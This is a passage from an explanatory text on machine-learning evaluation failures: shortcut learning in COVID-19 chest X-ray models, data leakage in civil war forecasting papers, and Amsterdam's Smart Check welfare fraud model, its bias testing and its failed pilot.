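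### Sixty-one papers and no usable model

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from X-rays or CT scans.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
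| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant after reading the full text | 319 |
| Passed the quality check | 61 |
| Described a model fit for clinical use | 0 |

The quality check mostly tested whether a paper explained its method fully enough for others to repeat it. Of the 215 deep learning papers that failed, 61% did not properly explain how the researchers chose their final model. A paper could fail even if its model was good, and the check excluded several papers from leading journals. The zero in the last row therefore covers only the 61 papers that passed, and a good model may have been among the other 258.

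Roberts and colleagues rated 54 of the 61 studies they assessed at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven as unclear in at least one. Only 13 of the 61 reported a test on outside data, and one of those had also trained on that data.

### Where the pictures came from

About half of the 61 papers used public image collections. Anyone could add images to many of these, and some of the images came from journal articles, which tend to show unusual or severe cases. Other people then merged the collections and released them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". The people who built one such dataset did not realise that one of the collections they were merging already contained another.

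If a dataset contains duplicate images, splitting it at random can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set, which is a form of leakage. If 30% of the test images are copies that the model has memorised, and it gets 70% of the others right, it will score 79% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70). One paper presented a test as external, although the test dataset already included both of the datasets used to train its model.

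Sixteen of the 61 papers took comparison patients from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, and most did not mention the children's ages. The patients with COVID-19 were generally adults. A model can separate these groups by, for example, the size of the ribcage, which would not help it detect COVID-19 in a ward where all the patients are adults.

The labels were also uncertain. The public collections did not guarantee that an image marked as COVID-19 came from a patient with a positive test. Of the 32 papers that used private data, 23 based their labels on RT-PCR or antibody tests. Some of the others took the label from the image itself, so their scores partly measure agreement with whoever read the image. Even RT-PCR labels are imperfect, because a negative result does not rule out COVID-19, and few papers recorded the time between the test and the image.

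Neural networks easily pick up differences between image collections. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from the X-rays. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.9997, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

### Why a random split hides the problem

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no connection with the task that would hold elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hospital A treats most of a region's COVID-19 patients and marks its X-rays with a round letter R. Hospital B uses a square one. A team collects 2,000 images:

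| | Hospital A (round marker) | Hospital B (square marker) |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 900 | 100 |
| No COVID-19 | 100 | 900 |

At both hospitals, 70% of patients with COVID-19 have cloudy patches in their lungs, and so do 20% of the other patients. The team shuffles the images, trains on 80% of them and tests on the rest. Hospital C, where the model will eventually run, puts a square marker on every X-ray. These are the AUROCs of three possible models:

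| What the model uses | Random test set | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Lungs only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Shuffling gives the test set the same mix of hospitals as the training set, so the round marker appears with COVID-19 equally often in both. As with the lender's held-back loans, the test score is a fair estimate of performance only on new cases from the same mix, but the team would naturally choose the model with the highest score.

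That model would be worse at Hospital C than its AUROC of 0.75 suggests. In the training data, only 10% of patients with a square marker had COVID-19, so even a patient at C with cloudy lungs would get a probability of just 28%, and with a cut-off of 50% the model would flag nobody there.

The team could find the shortcut by scoring each hospital separately. Every image from Hospital A has the same marker, so the marker-only model would score 0.5 there. But this check needs patients with and without COVID-19 at the same hospital. If all the COVID-19 images came from A and all the others from B, the marker alone would score a perfect 1.0, and no way of splitting the images would expose the shortcut. The team could not train on one hospital and test on the other, because the training set would contain only one label.

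Many of the 2020 datasets were like this. Joseph Janizek, a University of Washington doctoral student who studied them, described them as having "worst-case confounding" in a 2021 article from the university's Allen School.

### What the models were looking at

To see how much this mattered, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a neural network of a kind that several of the published models had used. They did this with two datasets:

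| | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from journal figures and websites | 112,120, from one American hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in the same region |

DeGrave and colleagues trained models on two datasets. Dataset I was assembled in the usual way. They expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts because all its images came from one region. They tested each model on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other. On the other dataset, AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 for one model and from 0.992 to 0.76 for the other, so the models lost roughly half or more of their advantage over chance, which is 0.5. Using images from a single region did not help much, probably because the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 still came from different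 sets of hospitals and different years.

DeGrave and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the drop. They tried simpler models, which some earlier work suggested would be less prone to shortcuts, but the drop was no smaller. They also tested whether it came from a difference in what the label meant in the two datasets. Journals print X-rays in which the disease is visible, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. When they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the drop remained.

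They then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on a journal figure, or the edges of the picture.

A saliency map only suggests what a model uses, so the researchers also edited the images. In one X-ray of a patient without COVID-19, replacing the side marker with one from a positive image raised the model's estimated probability of disease from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Replacing the marker on a positive image with one from a negative image lowered the probability only from over 99.9% to about 99%, so the model also relied on other features. Shoulders tended to appear at the top edge of the COVID-19 images, and moving a healthy patient's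 shoulders there raised the estimated odds of disease several hundredfold. Edits to a few images show that such details can affect a model's answer, but not how often they determine it.

Testing a model on images from other hospitals can also fail to reveal shortcuts. Radiographers usually X-ray patients from behind, but from the front if they are too ill to stand. A model that only recognised the direction would beat chance at almost any hospital, because sicker patients are more likely to have COVID-19 pneumonia. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify the direction and the patient's sex on outside images. They reasonably infer that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure the share directly.

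These models mostly wasted research time and probably did little harm to patients. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. Several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* describes a model that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays better than the human readers it was compared with. It also flagged 17 of 38 X-rays that the original radiologist had called normal, although the patients had tested positive. Its developers trained it only on emergency-department images, so it may perform worse on other patients.

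### Prediction models without images

COVID-19 models had problems beyond shortcuts in images. The BMJ review also covered models that used clinical data such as age, vital signs and blood tests. In the July 2020 update, all 232 models, including the 75 based on images, were at high or unclear risk of bias. The reasons included comparison patients who did not represent the people the model was for, and models fitted too closely to small datasets.

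Wynants and colleagues stopped assessing diagnostic models in the final version of their review, which covers studies up to February 2021, because COVID-19 tests had become widely available. They assessed 606 models, or evaluations of models, that predicted who would catch COVID-19 or how ill they would become. They rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. The most common fault, found in 67% of the 606, was too small a sample.

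A rating of high risk of bias is the reviewers' judgement of how a study was done, and does not prove that the model fails. But scores were lower on outside data, as in imaging. Among studies at low risk of bias, the AUROC (or its equivalent for outcomes over time) was between 0.77 and 0.93 during model development and between 0.56 and 0.78 on outside data. A few models, including Britain's ISARIC4C Deterioration model, still predicted adequately, so useful prediction was possible during the pandemic, at least of how patients would fare.

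### Shortcuts in newer models

The best-studied shortcut in chest X-ray models is detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, from the chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat it. A model that relies on the drain will mostly find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, and may miss the untreated ones who need help.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that models do better on chest X-rays that show a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model's AUROC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Sourget and colleagues later found the same pattern in six models pretrained on images and medical text.

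Pedersen and colleagues tested one of those six, MedCLIP, by training small classifiers on top of it. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than before. The model was also overconfident, meaning that its probabilities did not match how often patients had the disease.

That is fairly weak evidence of a shortcut, and the drain labels weaken it further. People had marked the drains in images with pneumothorax, but a model had marked them in images without it. The model labelled 46% of the test images without pneumothorax as showing a drain, which seems far too many. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images themselves and found a drain in three that the model had labelled as having none. Errors like these could hide a larger gap. The researchers also found an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

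Models can also use signs of one disease as a shortcut to detecting another. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces a tool that modifies chest X-rays, and reports this problem in many public models, including large pretrained ones. The shortcut can raise a test score when two diseases often occur together, but it will mislead a doctor whose patient has only one of them. Adding the tool's generated images to the training data removed the shortcut.

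Researchers can also check a dataset before anyone builds a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to only one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a classifier can separate patients with COVID-19 from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It only finds shortcuts that it has a detector for, so a dataset that passes could still contain others, such as side markers that correlate with the diagnosis.

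One common way to correct for differences between hospitals during training is to make the model ignore which hospital an image came from. This can work if the hospitals differ only somewhat in the share of their patients who have COVID-19. But if every COVID-19 image came from Hospital A and every other image from Hospital B, a model that could not distinguish the hospitals could not detect COVID-19 either.

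Janizek told Physics World that new model designs had made little difference, while better data had made a large one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply images of patients both with and without the disease. That would remove the marker shortcut from the invented dataset only if the proportion of patients with the disease were similar at each hospital. It would not remove shortcuts within each hospital, such as imaging the sickest patients from the front. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts, along with scanners, imaging protocols and an uneven mix of patients.

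## Civil war prediction and leakage from test data

Some of the COVID-19 models scored well because copies of their training images were also in the test set. A similar but harder-to-spot error led political scientists to believe that machine learning could forecast civil wars far better than older statistical methods.

Political scientists had long used logistic regression to explain why civil wars break out, based on data such as a country's income, population and form of government. In the 2010s, some began using the same data to forecast civil wars. Each example is one country in one year, labeled by whether a civil war began. Outbreaks are rare (one widely used dataset has 116 in 6,363 country-years), so accuracy is a poor measure, and researchers mostly compared models by AUROC.

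Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016) reported in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* that a random forest beat logistic regression on wars outside its training data, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.69 to 0.90 for three established models. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), in *Do the robot*, and Wang (2018), in a comment with the same title as the 2016 paper, also found that complex models performed much better.

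### Re-running the models

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found 124 recent papers on predicting civil war and read the code of the 12 that forecast it, used separate test data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 had errors, and these were the only four that had claimed complex models outperformed logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals in the field.

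In this table the first three rows are AUROCs for the best model of each kind. The last is accuracy, and comes from a 2019 paper by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen that was mainly about forecasting Supreme Court decisions:

| | Complex model, reported | Logistic regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
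| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

The corrected figures do not show that logistic regression is better. The test set in the 2016 paper contained only 19 outbreaks of war, so an AUROC of about 0.66 has a margin of error of roughly 0.13. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty for their model comparisons. One of them, which had no leakage, reported an AUROC of 0.85 from a test set with 11 outbreaks, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true value could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95.

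### How the outcome got into the test data

An earlier version of the study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), explains the error in detail. Muchlinski and colleagues had a separate test set, but more than 95% of its values were missing, and 70 of the 90 features had no values at all. They did not report this in their paper. They filled the gaps with a standard routine that estimates each missing value from similar rows, and they ran it on the training and test data together, with the outcome included.

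Researchers who want to explain past wars routinely fill gaps using all the available data, since they already know how each year turned out. A forecaster does not know how the years being predicted will turn out.

Here is an invented example with a simplified version of the routine. The only feature is farm exports as a share of the economy, and nobody recorded it for the four test countries:

| Country | Used for | Outcome | Farm exports on record | Gaps filled using the outcome | Gaps filled without the outcome |
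|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training | Peace | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | Training | Peace | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C | Training | War | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D | Training | War | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| E | Test | Peace | missing | 20% | 25% |
| F | Test | War | missing | 30% | 25% |
| G | Test | Peace | missing | 20% | 25% |
| H | Test | War | missing | 30% | 25% |

In the training data, farm exports average 20% for peaceful countries and 30% for countries at war. If the researchers fill each gap with the average for countries that had the same outcome, E and G get 20% and F and H get 30%. A model that has learned to predict more risk for countries with more farm exports has an AUROC of 0.75 on the training data and a perfect 1.0 on the test data. The test countries' export figures were all missing, so the perfect score came entirely from the outcome column. If the researchers ignore the outcome,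 they have to give all four countries the overall training average of 25%. The model then gives them all the same risk and scores 0.5, as it would on real countries next year with no export figures.

In the real data, the error helped the random forest more than it helped logistic regression, which made a fault in the data look like an advantage of modern methods. Farm exports were the random forest's most important feature. In the original records, the values for war and peace overlapped a great deal. In the filled-in training data they did not overlap at all, and the peaceful values sat in a narrow band. The filled-in test data had nearly the same band. A decision tree can learn that a value between two limits means peace, but logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so the risk it predicts can only rise or only fall as the feature increases.

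Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism with artificial data. They created 2,000 cases with one feature moderately related to the outcome, deleted some of its values at random, filled them in by the same routine and tested a random forest. The more values they deleted, the more accurate the model appeared, when its accuracy should have fallen. The best possible rule gets about 69% of such cases right with complete data, but only about 51% with 95% of the values missing.

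### How other researchers inherited the error

Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, downloaded a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in, then divided it into training and test data. In the original version, 17% of all values and about half of the farm export figures were missing. The outcomes were already in the inputs of both the training and test data, so a more careful split would not have helped. This is a small data cascade, because the error passed from one study to others through a shared file.

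Wang's comment was one of two published critiques of the 2016 paper. The other, *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* (Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, 2019), pointed out a different problem. Cross-validation means dividing the data into several parts and testing on each part in turn, after training on the rest. Muchlinski and colleagues had used one round of it both to tune their model and to estimate its error, which tends to make the error look too small. They published a reply with revised code, but the code still contained the mistake in filling in missing data, which nobody could have found by reading the papers.

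Kaufman, Kraft and Sen made a different mistake. Their inputs included other researchers' records of the outcome they were predicting, such as the number of civil wars in progress according to another dataset. They also predicted whether a war was under way rather than whether one would start, which is easier because wars tend to last. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leaking inputs, no model beat predicting that each year would be the same as the last, which is right 97.5% of the time.

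### Why nothing breaks later

The random forest had never been able to forecast civil wars with an AUROC of 0.94, and nothing about the world changed between the test and the correction. By contrast, a lender's model that fails after a recession worked before it. That model had learned something true about borrowers, and new labels can bring it up to date. If a government had used the random forest, the forecasts would have been poor from the first day, and a team monitoring the model for a decline might not have seen one.

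Kapoor and Narayanan point out that engineers can catch leakage by trying a model on a small scale before relying on it. Scientists seldom have that option, because the test score is itself the finding. No one had to act on the civil war forecasts, so no failure exposed their errors, and for several years researchers in the field were mistaken about what their new methods could do.

### The types of leakage

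Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types in three groups:

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | Scoring a model on the cases it learned from |
| | Preparing both sets together | Filling gaps in the civil war data |
| | Choosing features with both sets | Keeping the genes that best predict a disease across all patients, including the test patients |
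| | Duplicates | Copies of one X-ray in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | (no subtypes) | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs |
| Test data not from the population of interest | Training on the future | Learning from wars of the 1990s to "predict" those of the 1980s |
| | Related cases in both sets | Tissue images from one patient on both sides of the split |
| | Unrepresentative test cases | Leaving borderline cases out of a test of autism diagnosis |

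Whether a feature is legitimate depends on what the model is for, and only someone who knows the subject can judge. The blood pressure example resembles Epic's use of antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. The autism example resembles the Thai archive test, which left out the unreadable photographs.

Earlier writers did not count the last group, unrepresentative test sets, as leakage, and it could equally be classed as distribution shift. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes a model look better than it is.

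### How common leakage is

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that identified 294 papers with leakage. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. Counting unrepresentative test data as leakage hardly affects the total, because only one entry, with three papers, is listed for that reason alone.

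The total of 648 faulty papers comes without a count of all the papers examined, and a few reviews supply much of it. One review of research on predicting court decisions accounts for 156. Twenty of the 41 entries do give the number of papers examined, and in those, 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) were faulty, with a range from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% in two other reviews. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so 55% is not an estimate for science as a whole. But Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, with some reason, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

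Leakage also affects papers in prestigious journals. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that had been cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered the leak. Narayanan reports making such errors more than once.

Newer fields are repeating the pattern. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models in computer security, found leakage in 57% of the papers it considered. Its authors also added growing shares of the test set to the training data of models that look for flaws in code, and the scores rose almost in a straight line. (Language models may have met test problems in their original training as well, which matters for the standard test sets discussed later.)

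### How much each type inflates a score

A paper with leakage can still be roughly right. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the damage by running correct and faulty versions of the same analysis on 2,047 public datasets:

| Error | Average rise in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling features using all the data | 0.000 |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, computed on all the data | 0.021 |
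| Picking the best of ten model settings by test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random starting points | 0.045 |

Roth found that preparing training and test data together, which textbooks warn about most, usually does no harm unless the preparation uses the label, as in the second row. Roth did not test the kind of routine used to fill in missing values in the civil war data, but those routines also use the label.

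Choosing the model by its test score is more harmful at ordinary dataset sizes. Roth attributes about 90% of the 0.040 gain to luck when a dataset has around 1,900 rows. With 10,000 rows or more, most of the gain is real, because some models are better. The gain from picking a lucky starting point almost disappears at 5,000 rows.

These are averages over tidy tables whose rows are mostly unrelated. The drop from 0.94 to 0.64 in the 2016 civil war paper was more than six times the largest figure in the table, probably because almost every value in that test set came from the faulty routine. Roth's results are useful for deciding which errors to look for first, but they are a poor guide to how bad a particular case might be.

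### Info sheets, checklists and detection tools

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a model info sheet. Its 21 questions require researchers to argue that their training and test data are separate, that every feature is legitimate and that the test set represents the population their claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheet on the four civil war papers and concluded that it would have revealed every leak.

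But they already knew where the leaks were. A researcher who downloads a dataset with the missing values already filled in could truthfully answer that they did not prepare the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may falsely reassure a reviewer.

*REFORMS* (2023), by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, introduced a broader checklist of 32 items that covers a whole study, starting with its goals. The form, titled *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, begins with the population the claim is about. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines wrote *REFORMS*, including Michael Roberts, who led the review of COVID-19 imaging models.

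Software can do some of the checking. Roth cites a 2025 tool that reads the code of an analysis and tracks which rows belong to the training and test sets, and 93% of its warnings are correct. It could have flagged the joint filling-in of missing values if it had the code for that step. It probably would not have caught the problem in the two later papers, because they used a file in which someone else had already filled in the values. Leakage also leaves traces in the results. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), which deals with a dataset where the same people may appear in training and testing, lists unusually high accuracy and a lack of confusion between categories among the signs.

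There seem to be no published figures on how many researchers use the info sheets or REFORMS. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, still describes info sheets as something "investigators have proposed".

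## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city followed nearly all the advice that experts give on responsible AI. It found a bias in its first version and corrected it, and the corrected model did well in internal tests. On live applications, however, the model did no better than caseworkers, and it was biased in the opposite direction. What went wrong is harder to identify than the mistake in the civil war papers, which anyone could find by reading the code closely enough.

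Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that Amsterdam's own earlier tool had counted gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood as risk factors.

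### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to the investigations department if it looks suspicious. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, they find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases.

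The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also wanted to protect applicants. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, so catching a mistake early can keep them out of debt.

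The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. A score above 0.56 flagged the application and sent it to the investigations department. One employee there checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and someone in another department made the final decision.

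The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, and described the model in the Algorithm Register, the national register of government algorithms. In the entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city wrote that Smart Check could judge applications better than staff and that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now lists the model as out of use but still contains both statements.

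### The Participation Council's objections

The Participation Council, a group of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives that advised the city on welfare, refused to approve the project. City staff presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and two more meetings did not change the members' minds. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it.

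According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the objectors thought it was discriminatory to treat year of birth as a risk factor and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. They also objected to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and some other inputs, then went ahead with the model.

The complaint about proportion rests on the members' estimate that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Suppose a model caught 80% of the fraudulent applications and passed 90% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 applications, it would flag 24 of the 30 fraudulent ones and 97 of the 970 honest ones, so four in five flagged applications would be honest. The city was looking for serious mistakes as well as fraud, so the relevant share was probably higher than 3%. The objection would apply even to a model that treated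 every group identically, so passing a bias test would not resolve it.

### Labels only for people under suspicion

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. These are selective labels, which exist only for cases that someone earlier chose to examine. The lender in the loan project likewise has no labels for the applicants it turned away. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how reporters later tested the model and what they found.

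In an invented city with 1,000 applicants, caseworkers suspect people who live alone of hiding a partner, so they investigate them on slight evidence. They investigate people who share a home only when the paperwork looks clearly wrong.

| | Living alone | Sharing a home |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 500 |
| Applications with a serious error | 40 (8%) | 40 (8%) |
| Investigated | 50 | 20 |
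| Errors found | 15 | 14 |
| Error rate in the records | 30% | 70% |
| Errors nobody found | 25 | 26 |

The two groups make errors equally often, but in the records people who share a home look more than twice as risky. A model trained on the 70 investigations would learn to flag people who share a home. As with the rangers' poaching records, a test on held-back cases would not reveal the problem. The records also leave out 51 of the 80 errors, so the developers could not learn from them what those applications looked like.

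In this example, suspicion makes a group look safe, but it can also make a group look risky. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam lab that Amsterdam consulted, says that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud. This can happen when the label records what staff believed, whereas the invented city's label records what investigators proved. Amsterdam's label was somewhere in between because it recorded whether an application had merited investigation, which the city admitted staff could interpret in different ways.

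Other Dutch records may be skewed too. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency, found that the fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. A model trained on those fines could easily learn to repeat the pattern.

### Finding the bias

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women.

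The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before deploying a model. The caseworkers had erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Selective labels could produce this contrast. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker evidence, the records would contain more Dutch people who had done nothing wrong, and a model trained on those records would rate Dutch applicants as safer. The model did not use nationality as an input, but other inputs can be correlated with it.

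Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dividing the second row by the third shows that 53% of the Dutch and 40% of the non-Dutch did not merit investigation, so 47% and 60% did. Shares that high suggest that caseworkers had already picked these people out, as they had the training cases. From these records, the 13-point gap could mean that non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes, that staff judged them more harshly, or that staff investigated the Dutch with less cause.

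The city judged fairness by the measure in the second row, because it considered a needless investigation a burden that every group should bear equally. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off on this measure and 70% worse off on the one in the third row. Dutch applicants did worse on the measure in the last row, because flags on them were more often mistakes.

No adjustment can close all these gaps while the groups differ in how often they merit investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the blameless people in each group, these wrongly flagged people would make up 16% of all Dutch applicants and 12% of all other applicants.

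Chance may also have contributed to the gap in the second row. The four non-Dutch percentages could come from a group as small as 345 people, with 61 wrongly flagged. If the group was that small, the 17.7% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, as large as the whole gap between the groups. The difference between Western and non-Western nationalities was much larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

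### Reweighting the records

To remove the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among people who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those of Western nationality and less to the rest. Among people who had not, it did the reverse. Here is how that works on 1,000 invented records:

| | Records | Merited investigation | Weight if merited | Weight if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 600 | 270 (45%) | 1.13 | 0.89 |
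| Non-Western | 400 | 240 (60%) | 0.85 | 1.23 |

Each weight is the number of records expected if nationality and the label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Overall, 51% of the records merited investigation, so the expected number among the 600 Western records is 306. The actual number was 270, which gives a weight of 306/270, or 1.13. After weighting, the share that merited investigation is 51% in both groups, and an input that is only a clue to someone's nationality no longer helps the model predict the label.

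Amsterdam chose its weights to satisfy the principle that nationality should not predict the label. The weights added no information about people whom nobody had investigated. The lender facing covariate shift also reweighted old examples, but to match a new population that it could observe.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in tests, and internal testing showed it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap, which the city had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned it about this type of problem, pointing out that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still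 discriminate against migrant women.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, April to August according to the city's research site, and June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The city built Smart Check to flag fewer people, but it flagged more, and its flags were right about as often as caseworkers' flags. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

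The city's research site gives a more favourable account. It reports that the final evaluation found the model apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is the better source on performance, because its reporters wrote their own tests, which the city ran on the real data. But both accounts rest on a weak comparison. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. (The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed each application as well.)

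In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end in autumn 2024, but the organisation's account of its methods and the city both give November 2023. The councillors agreed to the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

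### What could explain the pilot results

The model flagged too many people because it learned from records in which more than half the cases merited investigation, which made its scores far too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose the true share was 50% in the training data and 7% in the pilot, and nothing else differed (a pure label shift). A score of 0.56, the cut-off, means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 gives odds of 0.096, so an applicant at the cut-off had only about a 9% chance of meriting investigation. To flag only people who more likely than not merited it, the city would have needed a cut-off of 0.93.

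Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but finds the change in bias harder to explain. The reweighted model had been balanced on the earlier applications, so something must have differed in the pilot. The applicants were a year or two more recent, and the staff who judged the flags may have applied a different standard. If the city also chose its weights using results from the earlier applications, part of the balance was fitted to those people. Researchers make a similar mistake when they choose a model by its test score.

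Chance could also explain much of the gap, because the sample was small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, a gap of 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points and the margin about 4. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the model was biased against women, and the city's word "inconclusive" seems fair.

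The reporters' analysis has a weakness too. When the city re-ran parts of its work for them, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. The new figures for the reweighted model also differed slightly from those in the city's published bias report.

### What people concluded from it

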